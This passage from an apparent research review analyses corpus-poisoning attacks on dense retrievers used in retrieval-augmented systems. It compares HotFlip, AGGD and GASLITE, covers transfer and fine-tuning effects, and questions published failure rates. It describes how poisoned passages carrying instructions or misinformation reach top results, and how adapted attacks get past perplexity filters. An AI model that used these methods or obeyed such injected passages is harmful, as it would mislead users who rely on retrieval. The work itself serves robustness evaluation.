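They also tried the method without a target ranking, by clustering a collection and imitating the document nearest the centre of each cluster. Success was highest on Touché-2020. They tentatively attributed this to its many relevant documents per query. If they used their own success rate in this test, the way that rate is defined could produce the result by itself.

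### More recent embedding models

Many companies now rent their embedding model from a provider, so an attacker can submit text and get a vector back but can't compute gradients. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single-query attack succeeds with only this access. They used 100 queries from each of 11 BEIR collections, one poisoned passage per query, cosine similarity and k = 5. They report recall at 5, which here equals ASR@5.

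Each passage was a fixed instruction to the reader, preceded by a short optimised prefix, ten tokens long by default. Finding a prefix took up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model. The instruction alone did not reach the top 5 on any collection. When a prefix was added, the main model, gte-modernbert-base, returned the passage for nearly every query on seven collections, including NQ and HotpotQA. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder, and the success rate typically passed 80% only when the prefix had about 15 tokens.

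Using the question as the prefix worked much less well than it had for PoisonedRAG, succeeding only about 20% of the time on ArguAna. This is probably partly because PoisonedRAG follows the question with false text about it, whereas this instruction is unrelated to any query. ArguAna's queries are also so long that a short prefix could hold only a fraction of one.

Chang and colleagues also measured the benign thresholds, which few other papers do. On NFCorpus, a small medical collection, the fifth-best ordinary passage had an average cosine of about 0.64 with the query, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. They found no relation between success and the size of the collection. These results directly support the view that the strength of competing passages matters more than their number.

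They then attacked eight embedding models on FiQA, including Contriever-MS, three sizes of Qwen3 and commercial models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. They describe the results as near-perfect, but elsewhere report an 80% success rate for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which is a 20% failure rate. Their claim of near-100% retrieval "across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models" is broader than the main tests, which used only one model on all 11 collections and ran the full set of eight only on FiQA.

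Prefixes built on one model often worked on another, unlike the universal HotFlip passages. Those built on OpenAI's model averaged a 74% success rate across the models and exceeded 60% on all except Contriever-MS. But prefixes from the smallest Qwen3 model succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. Single-query prefixes probably transfer better because they can use words related to the query's subject, which most retrievers will place near the query. The near-zero transfer rates for universal passages are therefore a poor predictor of how well single-query attacks transfer.

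### The settings side by side

The table lists retrievers from most to least vulnerable where the results support an order. The results for the universal attack come from Li and colleagues' rerun of the original code with 50 passages on NQ.

| Experiment | What the attacker knows | Queries tested | Measure | Retriever ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, single query | The exact question | 100 per collection | F1, k = 5 | No consistent order among Contriever, Contriever-MS and ANCE |
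| Kim and colleagues, single query | The exact query | 200 per collection | Poisoned passages returned, k = 10 | Contriever-MS, DPR |
| Chang and colleagues, single query | The exact query | 100 per collection | ASR@5 | No clear order among eight models |
| Kim and colleagues, trigger | The word "iPhone" | 200 per collection, with the word appended | Poisoned passages returned, k = 10 | Contriever-MS, DPR |
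| Li and colleagues, universal | NQ training queries | NQ test queries | ASR@20 | Contriever, Contriever-MS, ANCE, DPR-mul, DPR-nq |
| Li and Lupart, top document | The top-ranked document | Up to 100 per test set | ASR@10 and ASR@50 | SimLM only |
| Li and colleagues, no queries | The collection | Test queries of ArguAna and FiQA | ASR@20 | Contriever and Contriever-MS, well ahead of DPR and Dragon+ |

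Single-query tests often can't distinguish between retrievers because nearly all of them return the poisoned passages. A universal attack can also fail to distinguish between them if it is so weak that almost none return the passages. With one passage on NQ, the rerun succeeded on 1.0% of queries with ANCE and 0.0% with either version of DPR. With 50 passages, the rates were 34.5% for ANCE, 24.4% for DPR-mul and 7.0% for DPR-nq.

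## Attack effort and what a high failure rate shows

Neither version of DPR ever returned the single universal passage in Li and colleagues' rerun. A reader could take this failure rate of 100% as proof that DPR is robust to poisoning, but the inference needs three premises:

1. The attack failed on most of the queries tested.
2. The queries, the collection and k resemble those the retriever will face in use.
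3. No attack that a real attacker could afford would do much better.

The experiment measures how often this attack failed, and a reader can check the set-up in the paper. But testing one attack cannot show that every other affordable attack would also fail. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of attacks within an attacker's means, and $F(b)$ the retrieval failure rate under attack $b$. Robustness depends on the lowest of these rates:

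$$F^{*}=\min_{b\in\mathcal{B}}F(b)\ \le\ F(b_{\text{tested}})$$

Apart from sampling error, the measured rate is therefore an upper bound on $F^{*}$. A low rate shows that the retriever is vulnerable, but if the rate is high, $F^{*}$ could still be anywhere from zero to the measured value.

### More tokens, steps and passages

Chaudhari and colleagues tested how the length of the optimised string affects their trigger attack on Contriever. The trigger was "xbox" in every case.

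| Tokens optimised for retrieval | Ret-FR |
|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3% |
| 64 | 56.0% |
| 128 | 4.0% |
| 256 | 0.0% |

If Chaudhari and colleagues had stopped at 32 tokens, Contriever would have looked fairly resistant to this trigger. They also varied the number of epochs, or passes through all the token positions. The failure rate was 5.3% after four epochs and 1.3% after eight, and did not fall further at 16 or 32. Doubling either the tokens or the epochs doubles the running time. Without optimisation, a passage that merely repeats the trigger fails on every query, so effort alone can move the failure rate for this trigger from 100% to 0%.

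Their main result for "xbox" is a failure rate of 10.7%, which is higher than most of these figures. The paper doesn't report the number of tokens or epochs behind it. The attack on ChatRTX used 128 tokens and 16 epochs, and if the main experiments used the same settings, we would expect a failure rate of roughly 1% to 4%. The cause of the gap is unknown. An unlucky choice of 25 queries probably doesn't explain it, since the rate was 10.0% with 50 queries per run and 12.0% with 75. The passages in the main experiment also carried an instruction to the reader, and the paper doesn't report whether those in the token and epoch tests did.

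Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of passage length by attacking Contriever-MS on NQ with 50 universal passages and k = 20. The failure rate fell from 36.5% with ten tokens to 18.4% with 20, then stayed about level, at 19.1% with 50 tokens and 20.8% with 100. It may have stopped falling because the longer passages needed more replacement steps. The test appears to have used 5,000 steps at every length, which is an average of 500 attempts per position in a ten-token passage and only 50 in a 100-token one.

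The attack can also succeed more often than it did on the level part of that curve. When Li and colleagues reran the original code with 50-token passages, the failure rate was 4.0%, not 19.1%. They also recorded results for Contriever-MS every 1,000 steps up to 20,000. Success generally increased with more steps, and the improvement was much larger for a single passage than for 50. Their faster version of the attack takes about 0.06 seconds per step, or about 20 minutes for all 20,000 steps, so an attacker can easily run more than the usual 5,000.

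The faster version also cut the time to make one passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware, so an attacker can make 16 passages in the time one used to take. The extra attempts help because results depend heavily on the random starting text. For a single passage against Contriever on NQ, success averaged 73.1% over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points. An attacker can run several seeds and keep the passage that does best on the training queries, so an average over seeds understates what that attacker can achieve.

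The number of passages matters most for retrievers that look robust. In the original experiments on NQ, DPR-nq's failure rate was 100.0% with one poisoned passage, 96.2% with ten and 81.2% with 50. With 500 passages, all five retrievers returned a poisoned passage for at least half the test queries. An attacker who can open many accounts on a public website might well insert 500 passages, while one who has to get a file onto somebody's computer might insert only one. A retriever could reasonably count as robust against the second attacker but not the first.

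Attacks on some retrievers also need longer passages. ColBERT stores a separate vector for each token and combines many comparisons into one score, so changing a single token has less effect. When Zhong and colleagues attacked it with 50 passages on NQ, lengthening each passage from 50 to 250 tokens raised the success rate from 11.5% to 20.1%. A comparison at 50 tokens would have overstated ColBERT's resistance relative to the other retrievers.

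### Passages that carry a message

Most universal passages consist entirely of text chosen to raise the score, so they read as strings of unrelated words. An attacker who wants to spread a claim has to include it in the passage, which leaves less room for optimisation. Zhong and colleagues tested this by starting each passage with a fixed sentence of misinformation and optimising only the rest. The table gives failure rates for Contriever on NQ at k = 20.

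| Passages inserted | No fixed sentence | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 40.4% |

The sentence cut the success rate from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. Zhong and colleagues say that users would see the message after two or three queries. That is about right for ten passages, but with one passage a user would need eight or nine queries on average.

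The two versions also differ in their starting text. The free passages started as ordinary text from the collection, while the others started as the fixed sentence followed by mask tokens (blank placeholders). Starting from mask tokens had only a small effect without the fixed sentence, raising the failure rate from 1.9% to 4.2% with ten passages. The fixed sentence therefore probably accounts for most of the rise to 40.4%.

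The sentence may have such a large effect because Contriever averages over all the tokens to make a passage vector, so tokens that the attacker can't change dilute the rest. Suppose the free tokens would average a score of 3.0 against some query, the fixed ones average 0.5, and the benign threshold is 2.2. A passage with no fixed text scores 3.0 and clears the threshold. If 20 of its 50 tokens are fixed, it scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.0 and falls short. If the attacker lengthens it to 100 tokens with the same 20 fixed, it scores 2.5 and clears the threshold again. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because each token's vector in the real model depends on its neighbours, but it shows how a longer passage can offset the effect of the fixed sentence.

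Ben-Tov and Sharif set a looser limit on their attack, which could add 100 optimised tokens after a fixed message. In one test on MS MARCO with the E5 retriever, they promoted an invented phone brand after adding 200 passages that promoted its competitors. Ten copies of the promotional text alone never reached the top 10 for questions about buying a phone, even though the text was on the right subject. With an optimised ending on each copy, at least one reached the top 10 for 76.2% of questions that the attacker had not seen.

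Failure rates measured on passages without a message tend to underestimate how often an attacker who needs to deliver one would fail. When the passages do include a message, the failure rate depends on how much text the experimenter allowed around it.

### Better search methods

At each step, HotFlip picks one token position at random and shortlists replacements for that position only. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) points out that this can waste effort, because the search may return to a position where it has already tried every candidate. If no position has an improvement on its shortlist, the search keeps retrying candidates it has already rejected.

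The gradient is also only a rough guide. Su and colleagues found that it ranks the best replacement first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Good replacements are mostly near the top of the ranking, so going far down the list for a single position is inefficient. Their method, AGGD, instead takes a few top candidates from every position. With 30 tokens and 150 candidates per step, it tries the top five for each position. If none improves the passage, it tries the next five for each position. When they compared the shortlists from AGGD, HotFlip and a random search on Contriever, AGGD's contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time and HotFlip's less than 13%.

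They then attacked five retrievers with a single universal passage of 30 tokens, running each method for 2,000 steps. The table gives their results as failure rates at k = 20.

| Retriever | NQ, random | NQ, HotFlip | NQ, AGGD | MS MARCO, random | MS MARCO, HotFlip | MS MARCO, AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 19.8% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 33.1% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Contriever-MS | 67.5% | 41.6% | 36.6% | 86.1% | 77.3% | 75.6% |
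| ANCE | 69.0% | 34.3% | 19.1% | 50.6% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| DPR-mul | 96.3% | 94.6% | 93.1% | 93.6% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| DPR-nq | 98.3% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 94.8% |

AGGD made a large difference only for ANCE, where it cut the failure rate by 15 points on NQ and 17 on MS MARCO. Under random search on NQ, ANCE and Contriever-MS look about equally hard to poison, but under AGGD the failure rate for ANCE is about half that for Contriever-MS. A comparison of retrievers under one search method can therefore partly reflect how well that method suits each retriever.

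For DPR-nq, three search methods of very different quality reached nearly the same result, which is better evidence of resistance than any single row of failures. But this evidence is limited to one short passage, and all three methods maximise the same average score, so they could all be missing passages that a different objective would find.

These failure rates are also much lower than they would be on the full collections, because Su and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 passages for each test, which contains few passages that score highly for any given query. HotFlip reached ANCE's top 20 for 65.7% of NQ queries in this test, compared with 1.0% when Zhong and colleagues inserted one passage into the full collection of 2.7 million. The comparison between search methods is fair because all were tested on the same sample, but the rates are a poor guide to failure rates in a large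 system.

The MS MARCO results also appear to come from a small test. They are all multiples of 1/172, as 43 queries in each of four runs would produce. If so, AGGD did worse than HotFlip on DPR-nq by one outcome out of 172 and better on ANCE by 30.

### HotFlip against a stronger attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif's search method, GASLITE, makes three changes to HotFlip. It averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the text, so the estimates depend less on one exact wording. It replaces tokens at 20 positions in each round, which reduces the number of gradient calculations it needs. It also discards any sequence of tokens that would change when converted to text and back. Removing any one of the three reduced success by 5% to 16%.

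GASLITE does not simply test more candidates. The settings reported for the three attacks imply roughly these maximum totals for each passage:

| Attack | Optimised tokens | Steps or rounds | Candidate texts scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, HotFlip | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Su and colleagues, HotFlip or AGGD | 30 | 2,000 | 300,000 |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif, GASLITE | 100 | 100 | 256,000 |

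Longer texts take more computation to score, so the totals only approximate the computation used. They still show that the number of steps is a poor measure of effort when comparing different methods.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests with a single known query provide the clearest evidence against relying on one attack. They compared GASLITE with Zhong and colleagues' version of HotFlip and with "stuffing", which fills the passage with the target query. Every passage began with a fixed message. The table gives failure rates at k = 10 for six of the nine retrievers.

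| Retriever | Stuffing | HotFlip | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 3.9% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Contriever-MS | 41.2% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| ANCE | 69.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E5 | 41.2% | 64.7% | 0.0% |
| GTR-T5 | 43.1% | 72.5% | 0.0% |
| MiniLM | 66.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GASLITE succeeded in every attack on a known query against MiniLM, Contriever, E5 and GTR-T5. Judging by HotFlip alone, GTR-T5 and E5 would seem to withstand most of these attacks, and Contriever would seem harder to poison than MiniLM. HotFlip also did much worse than stuffing on Contriever, E5 and GTR-T5, though stuffing requires no access to the retriever's weights.

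Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute HotFlip's poor results mainly to the conversion between tokens and text. A retriever's tokeniser splits text into tokens, and different sequences of tokens can produce the same text. HotFlip may find an excellent sequence, but when the attacker writes it out as text, the retriever's tokeniser may split that text into a different one. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, Zhong and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the tokens directly. A real attacker can usually submit only text, so the same HotFlip passages could fail more often in practice than in the original experiments.

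The difference is also large for universal attacks. With up to 100 passages on MS MARCO, Ben-Tov and Sharif report success rates below 6% for HotFlip at k = 10, while GASLITE reached 53.9% on Contriever-MS. Zhong and colleagues had earlier reported 98.6% for HotFlip on Contriever with 50 passages, at k = 20. Ben-Tov and Sharif's test added a fixed message, required working text and used a shorter list of results, so HotFlip's reported success on MS MARCO can be very high or very low depending on the test.

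The same caution applies to GASLITE's failures. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried it on three more recent embedding models, including Stella, which has 1.5 billion parameters. It reached the top 10 for every known query on all three, but Stella was slightly more resistant to trigger attacks. They suggest that tuning GASLITE for larger models could reduce that resistance, so they do not treat the result as the most an attacker could achieve.

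Defences can also cause a high failure rate that lasts only until the attacker adapts. In tests on E5, Ben-Tov and Sharif filtered out passages that had a lower probability under a language model than any ordinary passage in the collection. The filter worked well against standard GASLITE passages, which are mostly nonsense. They then changed the attack to favour more natural text or to use only ten optimised tokens, and these versions kept most of their success after filtering. Zhong and colleagues' result for vector clipping has the same weakness.

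### Estimating the best possible attack

To see how much GASLITE could still improve, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an attacker who could insert any vector without finding text that produces it. They clustered the target queries and inserted each cluster's average query vector as if it were a passage. For trigger attacks with ten passages, GASLITE achieved most of the simulated attack's success on every retriever, and they conclude that GASLITE is close to ideal.

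They also used the simulation to estimate the effect of inserting more passages than they could feasibly build. For universal attacks on MS MARCO, success kept rising beyond the 100 passages of their real experiments, and even 1,000 would be only about 0.01% of the collection. The 99.5% failure rate for aMPNet with 100 passages is therefore partly a result of how few passages were inserted.

The simulation is a useful reference, but it doesn't give the lowest possible failure rate. Its supposedly perfect attack uses the average query vector, which maximises the average score rather than the number of queries that return the passage. Suppose two queries have the vector (1, 0), a third has the vector (0, 1), and the benign threshold is 0.9 for all three. The average query vector, scaled to length 1, is about (0.89, 0.45). It scores 0.89 on the first two queries and 0.45 on the third, so its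 failure rate is 100%. A passage with the vector (1, 0) scores 1 on the first two queries and 0 on the third, so its failure rate is only 33%.

An attacker with several passages also has to decide which queries each one should target. Ben-Tov and Sharif show that finding the best way to divide the queries is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They found that k-means clustering usually worked best, though another method did slightly better in some tests with few passages. A better division could lower the failure rate further.

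A true guarantee would have to cover every vector that an attacker could possibly produce. Let $F_{\text{vec}}$ be the lowest failure rate achievable with a given number of vectors, whether or not any text produces them. Every text has a vector, so for attacks limited to that number of passages,

$$F_{\text{vec}}\ \le\ F^{*}\ \le\ F(b_{\text{tested}})$$

A high $F_{\text{vec}}$ would prove that the retriever resists every such attack on those queries. The simulated attack can't prove this, because it uses one choice of vectors and a better one may exist. For retrievers that use the inner product, the bound may be useless. If one direction has a positive inner product with every query, a long enough vector in that direction outscores all the ordinary passages, and $F_{\text{vec}}$ is zero. The bound is then informative only if vector length is limited or the retriever uses cosine similarity.

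It also helps to check how close the failed passages came to the top results. With ten passages per trigger, GASLITE reached the top 100 for nearly every query on all nine retrievers, including those where it usually missed the top 10. For aMPNet, the failure rate was 73.5% at k = 10 but close to zero at k = 100. These passages are much closer to success than one ranked among millions of irrelevant passages, and they could reach a reranker if the system passes it the first 100 results.

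### DPR's separate encoders

Poisoned passages have high failure rates against DPR in most of the published tests, and Kim and colleagues suggested that its two separate encoders may be one reason. It seems plausible that two encoders are harder to attack than Contriever's one.

However, a white-box attacker only has to optimise through one of them. The query vectors do not change while the attacker edits the passage, so the attacker can compute them once and store their average, $\bar q$. The gradient for the token at position $i$, whose input vector is $e_i$, is then

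$$\nabla_{e_i}\bigl(\bar q^{\top}E_p(a)\bigr)=\left(\frac{\partial E_p(a)}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top}\bar q$$

The query encoder appears only through the fixed vector $\bar q$. Li and colleagues' faster attack works this way, and it was slightly more successful against DPR than the original code. With 50 passages, it succeeded on 12.0% of NQ queries against DPR-nq and 31.5% against DPR-mul. Both versions of DPR have separate encoders, so having separate encoders can't explain the large difference between them either.

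A shared encoder doesn't make a retriever easy to poison. Ben-Tov and Sharif define a single encoder for queries and passages, and their universal attack almost always failed on MiniLM and aMPNet. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' single-query attack got most of its passages into the results of DPR, which has separate encoders.

Separate encoders could still matter in two ways. They make copying the query into the passage less effective, because the passage encoder may give the same words a different vector. This affects attackers who can't use gradients. Training two networks could also place the query vectors in a region that few passage vectors come near, which would limit even a white-box attack. Researchers would have to measure this effect, since it would depend on the trained vectors. A fair test would train two retrievers on the same data, one with a shared encoder and one with separate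 encoders, and give the attacker the same budget against each.

The evidence that DPR resists universal attacks comes from tests with HotFlip and AGGD. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not include DPR among their nine retrievers, so their results don't show how well it would resist GASLITE. HotFlip's failures on E5 and GTR-T5 are a good reason not to assume that DPR would do well.

### Passages built for another retriever

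A failed transfer attack is the weakest evidence that a retriever is robust. Chaudhari and colleagues built trigger passages for Contriever and tested them on other retrievers with k = 5. Contriever-MS returned them 16% of the time, and DPR and ANCE never did. Universal passages, as noted earlier, hardly ever transferred.

Failed transfer is poor evidence that a retriever is robust. In Li and colleagues' transfer tests, passages made for other retrievers had at most a minimal effect on Contriever. Yet Contriever was the most vulnerable retriever in the experiment, and passages made for it reached its top 20 for about 99% of queries in the same paper.

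The passage probably fails on other retrievers because HotFlip fits it closely to one network. HotFlip uses that network's gradient to choose replacements that raise the score, and the objective does not reward a high score on any other network. Li and colleagues suspect that differences in how the retrievers represent individual tokens add to the problem. A second retriever may therefore score the passage like random text. This failure reflects how different the two retrievers are, and is little evidence of how well an attack using the second retriever's own gradients would work.

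A successful transfer is much more informative than a failed one. The 16% result shows that Contriever-MS can return poisoned passages even when the attacker has never used its weights. This rate is also higher than the rate for universal passages transferred between the same two retrievers, possibly because a trigger passage contains words related to the trigger that both retrievers respond to.

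Chaudhari and colleagues' attack on ChatRTX was also a transfer attack, because they built the passages on Contriever without knowing which retriever the application used. That retriever ranked the "xbox" passage first in a small collection of articles about games and returned the "credit" passage from among the Enron emails. The paper reports only examples and no failure rate, but these two successes show that keeping the retriever's identity secret does not always stop the attack.

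Low transfer rates offer some protection to a company with a private retriever, as long as the attacker can't obtain the weights or query the model often enough to optimise without them. Many systems don't have that protection. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that applications such as OpenWebUI, a chat program that searches a user's documents, use public retrievers. They inserted ten passages into the text of the Harry Potter novels. The passages had been built for OpenWebUI's default retriever, MiniLM, using MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter. At least one reached the top three results for 65% of 20 new questions. MiniLM had returned universal passages for only 0.9% of queries, but this attacker knew both the retriever and the subject.

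## Fine-tuning on a benchmark corpus

Contriever and Contriever-MS share an architecture and a pre-training method, so if one of them is easier to poison, the cause may be the fine-tuning on MS MARCO. Zhong and colleagues found a large difference. When they inserted 50 universal passages into MS MARCO, Contriever returned at least one of them in the top 20 for 98.6% of test queries, and Contriever-MS for only 34.9%. It is natural to conclude that fine-tuning on MS MARCO made Contriever harder to poison, but the conclusion needs three premises:

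1. Attacks succeed less often against the fine-tuned model.
2. Fine-tuning is the only difference between the two models.
3. The experimenters carried out the attack equally well on both.

When Li and colleagues ran the same code again, the rates were 97.7% for Contriever and 95.3% for Contriever-MS. The gap shrank from 64 percentage points to about two.

### The original results and the rerun

Both experiments used poisoned passages of 50 tokens and 5,000 replacement steps. The table gives ASR@20 for one, ten and 50 inserted passages.

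| Retriever | Experiment | MS MARCO, 1 | MS MARCO, 10 | MS MARCO, 50 | NQ, 1 | NQ, 10 | NQ, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Original | 75.2% | 92.2% | 98.6% | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever | Rerun | 62.3% | 92.1% | 97.7% | 80.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-MS | Original | 2.4% | 20.9% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| Contriever-MS | Rerun | 9.8% | 60.9% | 95.3% | 48.4% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
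| DPR-nq | Original | 0.1% | 2.6% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| DPR-nq | Rerun | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| DPR-mul | Original | 0.0% | 4.7% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR-mul | Rerun | 0.5% | 2.3% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | Original | 0.0% | 2.3% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| ANCE | Rerun | 0.0% | 0.9% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues averaged the rerun's rates for one and ten passages over five random seeds, but they ran the 50-passage attacks only once because the original code is very slow.

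Li and colleagues describe the original findings as generally reproducible, which is fair for most of the table. ANCE's rates, for example, differ by at most 1.4 points between the two papers. But for Contriever-MS, the rerun's rates are higher in every column, by 7 to 60 points. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the original paper, because success with one passage on NQ rose from 0.5% to 48.4%. They emailed the original team about it but had received no reply when they wrote their paper.

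One typo can't explain six different numbers. Zhong and colleagues' separate test of passage length also gives 80.9% for 50 passages on NQ, in line with the results for slightly shorter and longer passages. The random seed is also unlikely to be the cause, since the rerun's rate for one passage on NQ had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. Something probably affected every run on this retriever but no runs on the others, such as a different version of the model, but this is a guess.

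The rerun's 95.3% is also uncertain. All its 50-passage rates on MS MARCO are multiples of 1/43, which suggests that it tested only 43 queries, so the two models' results there may differ by a single query. Li and colleagues' faster version of the attack gave 97.2% for Contriever and 90.7% for Contriever-MS, and they ran it with five seeds even for 50 passages.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas used the faster attack again in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, which reports results for a model labelled "Contriever". These are much closer to their earlier rates for Contriever-MS:

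| Model and test | NQ, 10 | NQ, 50 | MS MARCO, 10 | MS MARCO, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, 2025 | 96.9% | 99.4% | 90.2% | 97.2% |
| Contriever-MS, 2025 | 82.5% | 95.4% | 63.2% | 90.7% |
| "Contriever", 2026 | 78.8% | 94.8% | 49.0% | 89.3% |

The 2026 model is therefore probably the fine-tuned one. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas also worked on the paper by Li and Lupart, which uses the plain name for the fine-tuned version. If the 2026 model is fine-tuned, its results support the rerun, using five seeds and the much larger MS MARCO development set. The 2026 figure for Contriever-MS would then be about 89% with 50 passages, far above the original 34.9%.

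### How many more passages the attacker needs

The rerun supports a weaker form of the first premise. Attacks still succeed less often against Contriever-MS than against Contriever in every column, but the gap narrows as the attacker adds passages. On MS MARCO, the gap is 52.5 points with one passage, 31.2 with ten and 2.4 with 50.

After fine-tuning, the attacker needed about ten times as many passages to get similar results on both collections. On NQ, one passage reached 80.1% of queries with Contriever, and ten reached 84.0% with Contriever-MS. On MS MARCO, one passage reached 62.3% with Contriever, and ten reached 60.9% with Contriever-MS. This difference matters if the attacker can insert only one or two passages, but ten passages are less than 0.001% of either collection.

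The third premise is doubtful even for the rerun. Both attacks ran for 5,000 steps per passage, but one may still have come closer to its best result than the other. Against Contriever-MS, extra steps helped a single passage far more than they helped 50 passages, and the gap between the models is largest in the single-passage test. Li and colleagues plotted the effect of extra steps only for Contriever-MS, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain if both attacks ran until they stopped improving. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a stronger attack and still found a large gap on MS MARCO with 100 passages at k = 10 (93.6% against 53.9%), which suggests that poor optimisation isn't the whole explanation.

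In fine-tuning, Contriever-MS learned from real queries, labelled passages and hard negatives, none of which Contriever had in pre-training. Comparing the two models can show that these changes together made a difference, but not which of them did.

Other kinds of fine-tuning may have the opposite effect. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* compares the Qwen3 embedding model with ReasonEmbed, which builds on the Qwen3 backbone and specialises in queries that need reasoning. With 50 passages, attacks succeeded on 5.2% of NQ queries for Qwen3 and 11.9% for ReasonEmbed. On MS MARCO, they succeeded on 0.3% of queries for Qwen3 and 10.1% for ReasonEmbed. The two models may differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due to the specialised training, but the results weaken the claim that more fine-tuning generally brings more resistance.

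### Attacks on the home corpus

The MS MARCO results for Contriever-MS could mean that fine-tuning makes the model harder to poison in any collection, or only on queries and passages like those in the fine-tuning data. A company that uses a public retriever on its own documents would benefit only in the first case.

In the rerun, Contriever-MS looked harder to poison on MS MARCO, the corpus it was fine-tuned on, than on NQ. With one poisoned passage, the attack succeeded on 9.8% of MS MARCO queries and 48.4% of NQ queries. With ten, the rates were 60.9% and 84.0%, and with 50 they were almost equal, at 95.3% and 96.0%.

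But Contriever has no home corpus, and its success rates were also lower on MS MARCO, so part of the difference must come from the collections themselves. Comparing odds (successes per failure) roughly allows for this. With one passage, the attacker's odds for Contriever fell from 4.0 on NQ to 1.7 on MS MARCO, a factor of 2.4. For Contriever-MS they fell from 0.94 to 0.11, a factor of 8.6. This leaves a factor of about 3.5 that might be due to the home corpus. With ten passages, the two factors are 3.0 and 3.4, which leaves almost no difference to attribute to the home corpus. The ten-passage drops differ much more in percentage points, at 5 for Contriever and 23 for Contriever-MS. But Contriever's rates are so close to 100% that a large change in difficulty barely moves them, so odds seem the fairer scale here.

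In the rerun, DPR-nq was not harder to poison on its home corpus, NQ. Fifty passages succeeded on 7.0% of queries there, compared with 4.7% on MS MARCO. The 4.7% may represent only two queries, but the difference was in the same direction and larger with the faster attack, which was run with five seeds (12.0% on NQ and 4.7% on MS MARCO).

In the rerun with ten passages, the attack succeeded less often on MS MARCO than on NQ against all five retrievers. This makes ANCE, which was trained on MS MARCO, look more resistant on its training corpus, and hides any such advantage for DPR-nq, which was trained on NQ. But MS MARCO is also more than three times the size of NQ. When Su and colleagues removed the size difference by drawing 10,000 passages at random from each collection, the results for ANCE and DPR-nq reversed. One HotFlip passage succeeded against ANCE on 76.2% of MS MARCO queries and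 65.7% of NQ queries, and against DPR-nq on 5.8% and 2.0%. Contriever-MS, also trained on MS MARCO, is the only one of the three with a lower success rate on its training corpus in both experiments, at 22.7% against 58.4% on NQ in the smaller one. Even this result is uncertain, because the 22.7% is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 12 points. For AGGD, their improved search method, the average was 24.4% with a standard deviation of 17 points.

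Su and colleagues also inserted the passages they had built on NQ or MS MARCO queries, one at a time, into collections that neither model was fine-tuned on. The table gives ASR@20 for HotFlip. In SciFact, the retriever's task is to find scientific papers relevant to a claim.

| Collection | Contriever, from NQ | Contriever, from MS MARCO | Contriever-MS, from NQ | Contriever-MS, from MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
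| Quora | 79.0% | 83.3% | 18.9% | 12.8% |
| FiQA | 69.7% | 78.5% | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| NFCorpus | 42.3% | 49.9% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| SCIDOCS | 27.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| SciFact | 24.5% | 21.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Contriever-MS returned the passage less often in every case, so the effect of fine-tuning against a single passage extends to corpora that weren't used for fine-tuning. But the attacker had optimised these passages for other queries. When Li and colleagues built about six passages from FiQA's own text, the passages reached the top results for more than 80% of its queries with either model. The low FiQA rates in the table therefore reflect the use of passages built for the wrong queries more than how well Contriever-MS could protect a financial search engine.

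Averages can also hide an occasional very successful run. With AGGD, passages built on MS MARCO averaged 15.7% on FiQA against Contriever-MS, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points. Four runs would produce numbers like these if three failed almost completely and one reached about half the queries.

### Possible mechanisms

With the inner product as the score, a poisoned passage $a$ reaches the top k for a query $q$ if

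$$\lVert E_p(a)\rVert\cos\theta>\frac{s_k(q)}{\lVert E_q(q)\rVert}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The right-hand side is the benign threshold divided by the length of the query vector. Fine-tuning could therefore make the attack harder by raising the threshold, by limiting how long a poisoned vector can get, or by widening the angles between the passage and the queries. Suppose a passage has length 8 and a cosine of 0.2 with some query, so the left-hand side is 1.6, and the right-hand side is 1.2. The passage would miss the top k if the threshold rose by half, if its length fell to 5, or if its cosine fell to 0.12.

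In small samples that contained hardly any passages relevant to a given query, one HotFlip passage succeeded on only 22.7% of queries with Contriever-MS, compared with 83.7% with Contriever. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed something besides the scores of relevant passages. Training on MS MARCO should raise those scores on that corpus, and so raise the threshold a poisoned passage must beat. A higher threshold is the most natural explanation for an advantage on MS MARCO, but the small-sample result counts against it as the main cause.

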